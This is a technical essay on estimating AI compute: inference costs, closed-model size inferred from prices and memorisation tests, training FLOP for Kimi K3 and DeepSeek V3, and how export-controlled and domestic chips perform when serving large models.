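In May 2026, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared the cost of using DeepSeek V4-Pro with that of GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model left after it excluded those that did much worse on public benchmarks or cost much more per token. On tasks that both models solved, DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher than GPT-5.4 mini's. NIST's earlier *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* had found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American models on cost as well as performance.

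The token prices show why the result varies so much between benchmarks.

| Price per million tokens | DeepSeek V4-Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Cached input | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

DeepSeek charges more than twice as much for new input, a fifth as much for cached input and 23% less for output. Suppose both models need the same number of tokens. At 25k input and 1k output tokens per request, DeepSeek is cheaper only if more than 90% of the input comes from the cache. For a short mathematics problem with a long answer, it is up to 23% cheaper. A 53% saving therefore requires either a large share of cached input or fewer tokens per solution.

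CAISI's comparison has two limits as evidence about compute. CAISI ran V4-Pro on rented H200s and B200s but calculated the cost from the developers' list prices, so the result depends on both companies' margins. The comparison also counts only tasks that both models solved, which leaves out the cost of each model's failures.

DeepSeek's low prices may still cover its costs. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs* puts the cost of running an August version of V4-Pro for agent work on a GB300 at about $0.011 per million tokens. Even DeepSeek's cheapest tokens, cached input, sell for more, at $0.0145 per million. DeepSeek's own costs may be higher than that estimate, since it can't legally buy GB300s.

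The cost of a given task can fall while the price of a token rises. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives the example of reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach that score. In December, GPT-5.2 on a low reasoning setting needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, but the total cost fell about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given task generally falls very roughly five- to tenfold per year, but warns that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of small models trained to imitate larger ones.

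Estimates of how many chips a country needs for a given amount of AI work therefore also depend on the number of tokens per task. That number changes with each model release and reasoning setting, and it can't be determined from a configuration file.

### From a closed model's price to its size

For a closed model, outsiders can try to run the calculation backwards. They subtract a guess at the margin from the price of a token to get its cost. Dividing the hourly cost of the chips by that cost gives the throughput, from which they can get a rough number of active parameters.

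Epoch AI does a simple version of this for GPT-5.5, which is priced at $30 per million output tokens, 7.5 times K2.6's $4. It guesses that OpenAI keeps half of its price as gross margin (what remains after the cost of serving) and that Moonshot keeps almost nothing. By these guesses, a million output tokens cost $15 to serve with GPT-5.5 and about $4 with K2.6, so GPT-5.5 must be considerably larger. GPT-5.4 mini, priced at $4.50, would cost $2.25 to serve and is probably smaller than K2.6.

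Epoch AI doesn't convert this into a number of parameters. If cost were proportional to active parameters, GPT-5.5 would have 3.75 times K2.6's 32 billion, or 120 billion. We can test this assumption on open models, whose sizes are known, by multiplying 32 billion by the ratio of each model's output price to K2.6's and comparing the result with the model's actual number of active parameters.

| Model | Output price per million tokens | Active parameters predicted from price | Actual active parameters |
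|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | $15.00 | 120 billion | 104 billion |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $3.48 | 28 billion | 49 billion |

The method works well for K3, which comes from the same company as K2.6, and underestimates DeepSeek's model by almost half. Predicting K3 from DeepSeek's price instead gives 211 billion, twice the true figure. DeepSeek has a different margin, attention design and chips, all of which affect its price.

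The estimate of GPT-5.5's size therefore depends on which open model we compare it with. If OpenAI and the open model's developer have the same margin, the estimate is 240 billion active parameters using K2.6, 208 billion using K3 and 422 billion using V4-Pro. If OpenAI has a 50% margin and the other developer has none, each estimate halves. The full range is about 100 to 420 billion, and other margin assumptions would widen it. If Moonshot's real margin is large, as the K2.6 calculation suggests, GPT-5.5 is larger relative to K2.6 than Epoch AI's guess implies.

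Response speed doesn't narrow the range much. CoreWeave (2026), a cloud company advertising its own speed, published Artificial Analysis' measurements of K2.6 at 11 hosts on May 11. The weights were the same apart from differences in precision, but speeds ranged from 22 tokens per second at the slowest host to 205 at the fastest. Since speed can vary this much with no difference in model size, we can infer very little about GPT-5.6 Sol's size from its 120 tokens per second against K3's 62.

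### Estimating size from what a model remembers

Two methods from 2026 estimate a model's parameter count from how much it has memorised, without using prices or chips. They assume that a model needs parameters to store knowledge, and they calibrate the relation between the two on open-weight models.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses 1,400 questions about facts that range from well known to very obscure, such as the year an institution was founded or the research field of a little-cited computer scientist. A model can't work out such facts by reasoning. Earlier research suggests a model can store only about two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so a model that knows more obscure facts should be larger.

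Li fitted a line to the scores of 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters:

share of questions answered correctly = 0.159 × log₁₀(parameters) + a constant

Each tenfold increase in model size adds about 16 percentage points to the score. Li estimates a closed model's size by working backward from its score, which magnifies errors. A score five points too high doubles the estimated size.

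Li tested the method by leaving out one open model at a time and predicting its size from the other 92. The typical error was a factor of 1.5, and 86% of the predictions were within a factor of three. The 90% range for a closed model is about a factor of 3.2 in either direction, which Li concedes is wider than the range for estimates from prices and speeds.

For GPT-5.5, the method gives about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The fitted line is based on only two open models above 1 trillion parameters, so the real uncertainty is wider than this range. The estimates also depend on how Li scores wrong answers. Different penalties change the results two- to threefold for some developers, and one scoring choice can inflate the largest estimates severalfold.

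How often a model refuses to answer also affects its estimated size. Li's parameter estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus fall from about 1.3 trillion for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8. Li attributes the fall to the later versions refusing more often, which lowers their scores, and treats such estimates as lower bounds.

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) uses famous texts instead of obscure facts. The test gives a model part of a sentence from a book such as *Alice in Wonderland* and checks whether it predicts the next word. Nearly every developer's training data contains these books many times over, so differences in accuracy should come mainly from size. Nikolić repeats the test with many books and excerpt lengths, combines the accuracies into a single index, and fits model size to the index on 19 open-weight models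 that don't use a mixture of experts. The index accounts for 95% of the variation in the logarithm of their sizes (R² = 0.95).

Nikolić claims only a lower bound on a model's size, and the bounds held for all 16 open mixture-of-experts models tested. A lower bound can show that a closed model is larger than its price suggests, but not that it is smaller. The method also assumes that the developer hasn't tried to hide the signal, for example by training the model not to recite books.

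Both methods estimate total parameters, not active ones. Li found that total size predicted the scores of mixture-of-experts models much better than active size did, which makes sense if the facts are spread over all the experts. To estimate active parameters, we have to assume a ratio. In the open models described earlier, about 3% to 5.5% of parameters are active. Applying those shares to Li's range for GPT-5.5 gives 45 to 830 billion active parameters.

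The price-based estimates, 100 to 420 billion, fall inside this range, but this is weak confirmation because almost any plausible size would. The memory-based method can rule out some extreme guesses about closed models, such as GPT-5.5 having only 100 billion parameters in total. Price gives a narrower range for compute per token, but only because it relies on guesses about margins that nobody outside the companies can check.

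## Estimating training compute

Outsiders can use an open-weight release to calculate how much arithmetic the model needed for each training token, but not how many tokens it was trained on. The weight files are the same size after one trillion training tokens as after a hundred trillion. The token count has to come from the developer's technical report or from a guess based on similar models. The memorisation tests that Li and Nikolić use on closed models don't help, because they calibrated those tests on parameter counts.

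Most estimates cover pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. The compute used in post-training, which then teaches the model to answer questions and carry out tasks, is harder to estimate.

### Counting training tokens

For pre-training, the rule of thumb is

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Two of the six operations are the multiplication and addition that every active parameter also needs during inference. In training, the software then compares the model's prediction with the actual next token and works backwards through the layers to calculate how each parameter should change. For every matrix, this backward pass takes two more matrix multiplications, each as large as the one used in inference. One calculates how the error depends on the matrix's input, a result the previous layer needs for its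 backward step. The other calculates how the error depends on the matrix's parameters. Each adds two operations per parameter, which makes six in total.

Updating the parameters takes additional arithmetic, but only once per batch. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) gives enough detail to calculate 2 to 8 million tokens per update, so this adds negligible compute per token. The rule uses active parameters because an expert that did not process a token has no effect on the prediction and receives no gradient from it.

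*Kimi K2* reports 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion pre-training tokens. Pre-training therefore took about 192 billion FLOP per token, or about 3 × 10^24 FLOP in total. Using the paper's more precise count of 32.6 billion active parameters gives practically the same result.

Total parameter counts can be badly misleading for estimating training compute. One of the LLM-jp-4 models is dense, with 8.6 billion parameters, and the other is a mixture of experts with 32 billion, of which 3.8 billion are active. Both trained on about 10.5 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP for the dense model and only 2.4 × 10^23 for the mixture of experts, which has nearly four times as many parameters.

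The rule also leaves out attention over earlier tokens. As in prefill, this attention adds about an eighth to K2's arithmetic for an 8,000-token text, and more if Moonshot trained on longer texts.

Token counts from different developers aren't directly comparable, because each splits text in its own way. *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion pre-training tokens with its own tokenizer and calculates that the same text would come to more than 15 trillion with any of the other tokenizers it compared. The compute estimate needs the developer's own count, since that is how many tokens the chips processed. Borrowing a count from another model adds an error of perhaps 20%.

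A larger uncertainty arises when a developer builds one model on top of another. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes the model as built on K2 by joint pre-training on about 15 trillion text and image tokens. If Moonshot started from K2's trained weights, the model was trained on about 30 trillion tokens in total, using nearly 6 × 10^24 FLOP. If Moonshot reused only the design and trained from scratch, the figure is about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. K2.6 has the same architecture as K2.5, so its configuration file can't show which is true either.

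### Counting chip-hours

The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chip-hours × 3,600 × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation

Utilisation here means the share of the chips' peak arithmetic speed used to train the model. It falls below 100% for the same reasons as in inference.

DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s. In the Epoch AI article *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) use a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s for an H800 in 16-bit arithmetic and assume 15% to 35% utilisation for pre-training. At that peak speed, the chips would have performed 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP over the reported GPU-hours, so the assumed utilisation gives an estimate of 1.5 to 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

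DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to its technical report, so the first method gives a single estimate of 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The chips could have performed 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, so the two methods agree if utilisation was about 33%.

| Peak speed assumed for the H800 | FLOP/s per chip | Implied utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 989 trillion | 33% |
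| 8-bit, as Denain and Wu list it | 1,513 trillion | 22% |
| 8-bit, at twice the 16-bit speed | 1,978 trillion | 17% |

The 8-bit rows matter because DeepSeek did much of V3's arithmetic at 8 bits. Nvidia's data-centre chips normally run twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, which is why the last row differs from Denain and Wu's figure. All three results fall within Denain and Wu's range of 15% to 35%, and counting attention would raise each by perhaps a tenth. DeepSeek's chip-hours and token count are therefore consistent. Both numbers come from DeepSeek, so this checks only their plausibility and would not reveal whether a developer had adjusted them to match.

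The check works only if each method uses the same chip speed throughout. Combining the 33% utilisation with the 8-bit speed would give 5.0 × 10^24 to 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP for V3, up to twice the first method's result.

Developers also use the chip-hours method to plan training runs. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model with 688 billion parameters, 33 billion of them active. Its developers had 512 Nvidia B200 GPUs for about 70 days, or 860,000 GPU-hours. They calculated how many FLOP those chips could supply and designed the model to fit that budget. At a 16-bit speed of about 2,250 trillion FLOP/s per chip, and with Denain and Wu's range of utilisation, the budget is 1.0 to 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, enough for 5 to 12 trillion training tokens. The upper end could be higher, because Denain and Wu chose a low range to reflect the H800's slow links.

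Without a token count, chip-hours usually give an estimate within a factor of two or three. But they include time that the first method misses, such as time spent on crashes and repeated steps, if the developer counts those hours.

### Kimi K3

K3's compute per training token is well established. Tim Rots, who independently implemented the model from Moonshot's technical report, arrived at 104.1 billion active parameters, which matches the count from the configuration file. By the rule of thumb, each training token took about 6.2 × 10^11 FLOP, more than three times as much as for K2.

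K3's training compute is hard to estimate without the number of training tokens. The abstract of Moonshot's 47-page report doesn't give it, and neither does *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, a detailed account of the report in the newsletter codepointer. The table below shows the training compute that different token counts would imply. All figures are calculated except the token counts of other models.

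| Assumed training tokens | Training compute, FLOP | Basis for the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5 trillion | 7.8 × 10^24 | Same count as Motif 3 |
| 15.5 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | Same count as K2 |
| 32 trillion | 2 × 10^25 | Count needed to match Epoch AI's figure for the largest Chinese training runs |
| 160 trillion | 1 × 10^26 | Count needed to reach a threshold used in several AI laws and rules |

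Training K3 would have taken 10^26 FLOP only if Moonshot had used about ten times as many tokens as for K2. That seems unlikely, since the K2 report describes high-quality text as increasingly scarce. The best guess for pre-training is 1 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP, though this is based on what other developers did rather than on anything in K3's files.

According to its abstract, K3 improves "overall scaling efficiency" about 2.5-fold over K2. Codepointer explains that Moonshot fitted a curve to each design showing how prediction error falls as training compute rises, and that K3's design reaches K2's error with 2.5 times less compute. K2 used 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so K3's design would need about 1.2 × 10^24, or about 2 trillion tokens, to match it. The 2.5-fold figure isn't enough to work out how far past that point Moonshot trained K3. Two models with the same training compute can also differ considerably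 in quality, since the efficiency gain came from a mix of architecture, data and training methods.

K3's long context also complicates the claim that the weights determine the compute per token. In the 24 MLA layers, each token attends to everything before it, so the compute it needs depends on the length of the text. Rots's summary of the training method lists four stages, with training texts of 8,000, 64,000, 256,000 and about a million tokens.

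| Length of training text, in tokens | Attention arithmetic, relative to the rest of the model |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | 2% |
| 64,000 | 19% |
| 256,000 | 74% |
| 1 million | about 300% |

These figures assume that the software expands the compressed keys and values during training, as it does in prefill. A token in a million-token text then takes about four times as much compute as the rule of thumb predicts. If Moonshot ran a tenth of all tokens through that last stage, K3's training compute would be about 30% higher than in the earlier table. Developers usually run few tokens through the long-text stages, so the true increase is probably smaller.

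### Reinforcement learning

Much of the recent progress in reasoning and agent models comes from reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which the model attempts tasks and the software rewards successful attempts. The six-operation rule covers learning from an attempt but omits the compute needed to generate it. Generation takes at least two operations per active parameter per token and learning takes six, so the total is at least eight, or about 8.3 × 10^11 FLOP per token for K3.

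That is only a third more arithmetic than pre-training, but it takes far more chip time because generating attempts is decode, which leaves most of a chip's arithmetic units idle. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning in the body of their article but 1% to 10% in its appendix.

The number of tokens is again unknown for K3, but Codepointer reports that Moonshot created about 51 million sandboxes, isolated virtual computers in which the model can run commands, for training and evaluation. If, for illustration, the model wrote 10,000 tokens in each, that would be about half a trillion tokens and 4 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 4% of the pre-training estimate of 10^25. At 100,000 tokens each, it would be 4 × 10^24 FLOP, or more than 40% of pre-training. Some of the sandboxes were copies for checking answers and others were for tests, which would lower both estimates,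 but the model also has to read the output of its commands, which would raise them.

The released weights contain even less information about this stage than about pre-training. Moonshot ran reinforcement learning on nine separate full-size models, one for each combination of three subject areas and three levels of reasoning effort. It then trained one model to match all nine and released only that one. Outsiders cannot tell from the K3 weights how much compute went into the other nine.

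The reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1 took little compute. The first version of the R1 paper gave no compute figures, and Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) suspected in the SemiAnalysis article *DeepSeek Debates* that the company was hiding how many GPUs it had. In the version that *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek put the cost at $294,000, or about 147,000 H800-hours at $2 each. That is about 5% of the hours used to train V3. But R1 was an early reasoning model, and later developers have had good reason to use more compute at this stage.

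### Experiments and failed runs

Both methods usually estimate only the compute for the final training run, which produces the released weights. Before that run, the developer also uses compute to test designs at small scale, generate synthetic data, and train models that it abandons partway or never releases.

Denain and Wu estimate how much of the total this leaves out. Z.ai and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Both publish most of their models, so Denain and Wu could take the estimated training compute of each published model from Epoch AI's database and convert it into dollars with the chip-hours formula, at $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. They compared the result with the reported spending, shifted by one quarter because developers pay for a model's training some months before its release.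 They took a third case, OpenAI, from an earlier Epoch AI estimate.

| Company and period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs | Final runs, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax, Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai, second half of 2024 to first half of 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

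The shares are uncertain because they depend on the assumed utilisation and on unpublished token counts for some models. MiniMax's share also includes Hailuo 02, a video model with an estimated cost of $5 million to $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models reduces the share to about 12%, which is too low because the total still includes spending on Hailuo experiments. Z.ai's spending figure covers only computing bought from other companies, not the hardware it owns, so its real share may be lower than 12.3%.

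The shares also measure spending rather than FLOP. Experiments use chips less efficiently than a long final run, because the chips sit idle between jobs and while engineers fix errors. The final run's share of a company's total FLOP is therefore larger than its share of the spending.

Companies that follow the leaders might spend less on experiments, since they can copy ideas that already work. MiniMax's higher share for the final run fits this, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question. If the effect is real, a final run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP could involve quite different amounts of total effort at a leading company and at one that is catching up.

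### Training on another model's outputs

A developer can also save compute by training on text that another model wrote, a technique called distillation. Neither estimation method includes the compute that went into the other model. For example, Moonshot had a language model rewrite some of K2's pre-training text in different styles, and the 3 × 10^24 FLOP for K2 leaves out the compute used for that rewriting.

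A small amount of text can have a large effect. Denain and Wu cite a disclosure by Anthropic that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Anthropic's Claude models. Even at 10,000 tokens each, these would total 130 billion tokens, less than 1% of the number in K2's pre-training. Patel and colleagues point to a similar case in the R1 paper, where DeepSeek used 800,000 samples of a reasoning model's output to turn smaller models into reasoning models. They also believe that part of DeepSeek's own training data came from OpenAI's models. If so, V3's 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP understates the compute behind the model's abilities, but nobody can calculate by how much from token counts.

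### The $5.6 million figure for DeepSeek-V3

The best-known training estimate is DeepSeek's figure of $5.576 million for V3, which the company calculated by multiplying 2.788 million GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour. When R1 made DeepSeek famous in January 2025, many commentators mistook this figure for the whole cost of developing a frontier model and compared it with the hundreds of millions of dollars that American companies were spending. They concluded that developers no longer needed large numbers of advanced chips. On January 27, Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value, according to *DeepSeek* (Allen 2025), congressional testimony by Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, with an attached report on the company.

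Patel and colleagues compare this to taking one item from a product's parts list and calling it the cost of the product. The figure covers the GPU time for the training run but leaves out research, staff and the cost of owning the hardware. Their example of an omitted cost is multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek spent several months and much GPU time developing before V3.

Allen made the same point to Congress. He said the total left out the hundreds of experiments before the final run, post-training, and the cost of serving the model. He was slightly wrong about post-training, because DeepSeek's breakdown includes about 5,000 GPU hours for it, or 0.2% of the total. The total does leave out the reinforcement learning for R1, because R1 came after V3.

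Critics of the $5.6 million figure then gave much larger ones. Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek's servers cost about $1.6 billion to buy and another $944 million to operate, and Allen repeated their server estimate in his testimony. But this is not the cost of V3 either. Patel and colleagues note that DeepSeek shares the GPUs with its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, for trading, research, inference and training. The servers also last for several years and are used for many models. The estimate relies on SemiAnalysis's model of the chip market, and DeepSeek has not published a figure that could confirm it.

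$5.6 million is believable as the cost of the final run alone. The token count implies a normal level of utilisation, and the estimated cost of K2's run is similar. At V3's utilisation of 33%, K2's 3 × 10^24 FLOP would take about 2.5 million H800-hours, or $5 million at the same rental price. With Denain and Wu's full ranges for utilisation and rental price, K2's run would have cost between $3.6 million and $17 million.

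The fair comparison is therefore between final training runs. Patel and colleagues put the training cost of Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the tens of millions of dollars. On that basis, V3 was perhaps two to twenty times cheaper, which is a real achievement but a much smaller gap than the comparison with entire budgets suggested. Part of this gap was expected, since Patel and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls about fourfold each year.

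## Which chips can serve a model, and how many are needed

Export rules divide chips into those that Chinese companies may buy and those they may not. Open weights let anyone test how much this division matters by running the same model on chips from both groups. Chinese companies have never been allowed to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the B200, the B300, and the GB200 and GB300 racks). Nvidia's H20 and H200 have at times been available under licence, and Huawei's Ascend chips are the main domestic alternative.

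### Whether the weights fit

A chip can serve a model only if it and the chips linked to it have enough combined memory to hold the weights. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 TB, and most servers have eight chips. The memory figures in the table below come from the chips' specifications, and the other columns are calculated.

| Chip | Memory per chip | Memory of eight chips | Chips needed for K3's weights alone |
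|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 640 GB | 20 |
| H20 | 96 GB | 768 GB | 17 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 1,128 GB | 12 |
| Ascend 950DT | 144 GB | 1,152 GB | 11 |
| B200 | 192 GB | 1,536 GB | 9 |
| B300 | 288 GB | 2,304 GB | 6 |

Eight B200s have 24 GB too little memory to hold K3. Storing the parameters outside the experts at 8 bits instead of 16 would save about 55 GB, but that would leave only about 31 GB for all users' caches and the software. Of the servers in the table, only the B300 holds K3 comfortably.

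The real minimum is often higher than the number in the last column. Serving software usually splits each matrix evenly, so the number of chips has to divide both K3's 96 attention heads and its lists of 7,168 numbers. Hyperstack, a company that rents out GPUs, explains that this makes 32 the only workable number of H100s, because 16 would hold only 1.28 TB, too little for K3. The company ran K3 on 32 H100s for $64 an hour.

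The usual workaround is therefore to join several servers over a network, which is much slower. In a user's test reported on Hugging Face, K3 ran on 16 H200s in two servers and produced 16.8 tokens per second for a single user. With 54 requests at once, it produced about 147 tokens per second in total, or fewer than 3 per request. At an ownership cost of $1.22 an hour for each H200, that is about $37 per million output tokens, more than twice Moonshot's list price. A tuned system would do better, since throughput was still rising at 54 requests and the test was run within days of the weights' release.

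Memory was tight even with 16 chips. The weights took up 103 GB of each chip's memory, which left room for about 309,000 tokens of the cache that grows with conversation length. That is enough for two coding-agent sessions of the median length that SemiAnalysis uses in its tests.

The tester blames the low speed on number formats. Moonshot trained K3 for 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, according to NVIDIA, but the H200 has no circuits for that 4-bit format, so the software expands the weights to 16 bits before multiplying. This can't be the whole explanation, because the measured time per token was 60 ms. By the simple rule, 16 H200s need about 2 ms to read the data for one token and far less to do the arithmetic, even at 16 bits. Most of the 60 ms probably went to exchanging data between chips and to software not yet tuned for the H200.

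*Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026) simulates K3 on 192 combinations of server layout, network and ways of dividing the model. The results also point to communication, which takes 89.4% of the average completion time. The slowest combination takes about 16 times as long as the fastest. This spread is more useful than the average, which depends on which networks the study includes.

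Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked accelerators for K3 because, according to Hyperstack, the model runs more efficiently when more chips share fast connections. SemiAnalysis compared eight-chip B300 servers with GB300 racks, which use the same generation of GPU at nearly the same hourly cost. At 76 tokens per second per user, K3 costs $0.14 per million tokens on the B300 and $0.036 on the GB300, so each GPU in the rack processes about four times as many tokens.

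The gap comes from the connections between GPUs. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* finds that the rack delivers up to 4.4 times the throughput per GPU of B200 servers on a smaller model. Inside the rack, GPUs exchange data while they compute, so the transfers add almost no time. GPUs in separate B200 servers have to wait for the network, as do GPUs in separate H100 servers in the SGLang test.

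### DeepSeek R1 on Nvidia's chips

DeepSeek R1 fits on more kinds of server than K3, so it allows a wider comparison. SemiAnalysis has run it on most of Nvidia's recent chips, using requests with 8k input tokens and 1k output tokens. The results below are in tokens per second per chip and include input tokens, so only a ninth of each figure is output.

| Tokens per second for each user | H100 | H200 | B200 | GB200 rack | GB300 rack |
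|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 739 | – | 5,215 | – | 8,703 |
| 54 to 57 | 554 | 1,302 | – | 6,310 | 8,552 |
| 65 to 71 | 281 | 1,065 | 2,846 | 6,057 | 7,167 |
| 94 to 100 | about 150 | 779 | – | 4,759 | 5,667 |

The B200 figures come from SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — B200 vs H100*. The rest come from the firm's other pairwise comparisons, except the last H100 figure, which is calculated from the cost per token in SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar*. The speeds within a row differ slightly, so small differences between neighbouring columns mean little.

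The H100 and the H200 have the same arithmetic speed and the same total processing performance (TPP) under US rules. But the H200 produces more than twice as many tokens at around 55 tokens per second per user, and about five times as many at the highest speeds. The H200 has 76% more memory, and General Compute, another cloud company, lists its bandwidth at 4.8 TB/s against the H100's 3.35. Memory capacity probably matters more than bandwidth here, because R1's 671 GB of weights fit in eight H200s but not in eight H100s, so the H100s have to send data over the slower network between servers. Some of the gap may also reflect how much effort engineers put into each chip.

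The Blackwell racks far outperform both. At 65 tokens per second per user, SemiAnalysis measured 6,057 tokens per second on each GB200 and 1,065 on each H200. In these tests the H200 delivers 15% to 18% of the current generation's inference performance, which counts against Somala's claim in *Ban the H20*, an essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, that a chip one generation old might deliver 60% to 70%.

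The gap narrows when users accept slower answers. The SGLang team decoded 2,800 tokens per second on each H100, but each user received only 11 tokens per second. For a service that processes documents overnight, older chips are much closer to competitive than the table suggests.

The H200 figures are also uncertain. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* gives 982 tokens per second at 50 per user, while the table gives 1,302 at 57. Throughput should be higher at the slower speed, so the two results probably come from different software. An error of a third wouldn't change the ranking.

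### Why the H20 is better than its arithmetic speed suggests

The H20 can perform 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, 15% of the H800's 1,979 trillion, but it reads memory faster, at 4.0 TB/s compared with 3.35 TB/s.

By the simple rule, this trade lets the H20 read weights faster than the H800 during decode but makes it slower at computing each token. Suppose DeepSeek R1 runs on 16 chips with conversations of about 4,900 tokens. Each chip holds about 42 GB of weights, which an H20 reads in 10.5 ms and an H800 in 12.5 ms. Each new token needs 74 billion FLOP for the active parameters and 87 billion for attention, which together take 0.54 ms on the H20 and 0.08 ms on the H800. Reading one user's cache takes about 0.05 ms on either chip. All the results in the table are calculated.

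| Users per chip | H20, tokens per second per chip | H800, tokens per second per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 740 | 620 |
| 32 | 1,840 | 2,270 |
| 128 | 1,840 | 6,700 |

With few users per chip, the H20 and H800 both spend their time reading weights, which the H20 does about 20% faster. Somala cites the same 20% advantage over the H100 at small batch sizes. At about 21 users per chip, the H20's arithmetic speed becomes the limit and its throughput stops rising. The H800 overtakes it at about 25 users, and its throughput keeps rising until around 400. The H20 therefore beats the H800 only when few people share each chip, which is an expensive way to run a service.

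Measurements at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company that runs R1 on H20s, show the same change. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Together with SGLang*, varied how many tokens the draft layers guess ahead. With one user per chip, more guessing raised throughput from 43 to 52 tokens per second, because the arithmetic units had spare capacity to process guesses that were later rejected. With 32 users per chip, the units had no spare capacity, so more guessing cut throughput from 675 to 554 tokens per second.

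The next table compares the H20 with other chips on R1, using prompts of about 4,000 tokens. In each case, the team measured prefill and decode separately, and users received 18 to 21 tokens per second.

| System | 8-bit arithmetic, trillion FLOP/s | Prefill, tokens per second per chip | Decode, tokens per second per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20, Ant Group | 296 | 2,060 | 675 |
| H100, SGLang | 1,979 | 6,288 | 2,172 |
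| H800, DeepSeek's test run | 1,979 | 7,839 | 2,325 |
| Ascend 910, Huawei | about 1,500 | 5,655 | 1,943 |

The H20 has 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but achieves 31% of its decode throughput and 33% of its prefill throughput. The prefill result is surprising because arithmetic speed limits prefill. By the simple rule, the H20s ran prefill at about 57% of their peak speed and the H100s at about 26%. Ant Group kept each prefill job inside one server, where the H20's links are fast, while the SGLang team spread the experts over several servers, which added network delays.

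A limit on FLOP/s therefore underestimates the H20 about twofold at large batch sizes and more than sixfold at the smallest. It also misses later increases in the chip's memory. LMSYS describes a version of the H20 with 141 GB instead of 96, and the extra memory does not change its TPP.

The newer version of the H20 can serve larger models. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) reports that eight of these chips produced 271 tokens per second for a single user of V4-Pro, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model. The reported figure for B300s is 383.7 tokens per second, 1.42 times as high. The B300 has 1.67 times the memory bandwidth and about 46 times the peak arithmetic speed, comparing its 4-bit speed with the H20's 8-bit speed. With one user, the bandwidth ratio is a far better guide to relative serving speed than the arithmetic ratio.

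That test measures latency, but few operators give eight chips to one customer. With more users, LMSYS reports 4,670 output tokens per second per server, or 584 per chip, with each user getting about 36 tokens per second. Prefill reached at most 8,450 input tokens per second per server. At these rates, a V4-Pro request with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens would take about 7.6 chip-seconds of prefill and 1.7 of decode, so an operator would need more than four H20s for prefill for every one for decode. If 90% of the prompt came from the cache, prefill would take less than half as long as decode. The H20 therefore suits coding agents, which reuse most of their prompts, much better than services where most of the input is new.

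LMSYS also raised V4-Pro's decode throughput on the H20 from 320 to 703 tokens per second, at 32 requests per chip, through software improvements to the draft model, the placement of experts and the low-level routines.

### Huawei's Ascend systems

Huawei's main competitor to Nvidia's racks is the CloudMatrix384, which connects 384 Ascend 910 chips and 192 ordinary processors through one fast network and fills 16 racks. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes serving R1 with 160 chips for decode and 96 for prefill. Each Ascend 910 contains two dies (pieces of silicon), and the decode group is large enough to give each die a single expert, which shortens the wait for the slowest die.

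Each chip decoded 1,943 tokens per second, 84% to 89% of the H800 and H100 rates in comparable tests. Throughput fell to 538 tokens per second per chip when the team required a new token every 15 ms for each user, or about 67 per second. The team had quantized the model to 8-bit integers, and the quantized model scored within about two points of DeepSeek's own service on 16 benchmarks.

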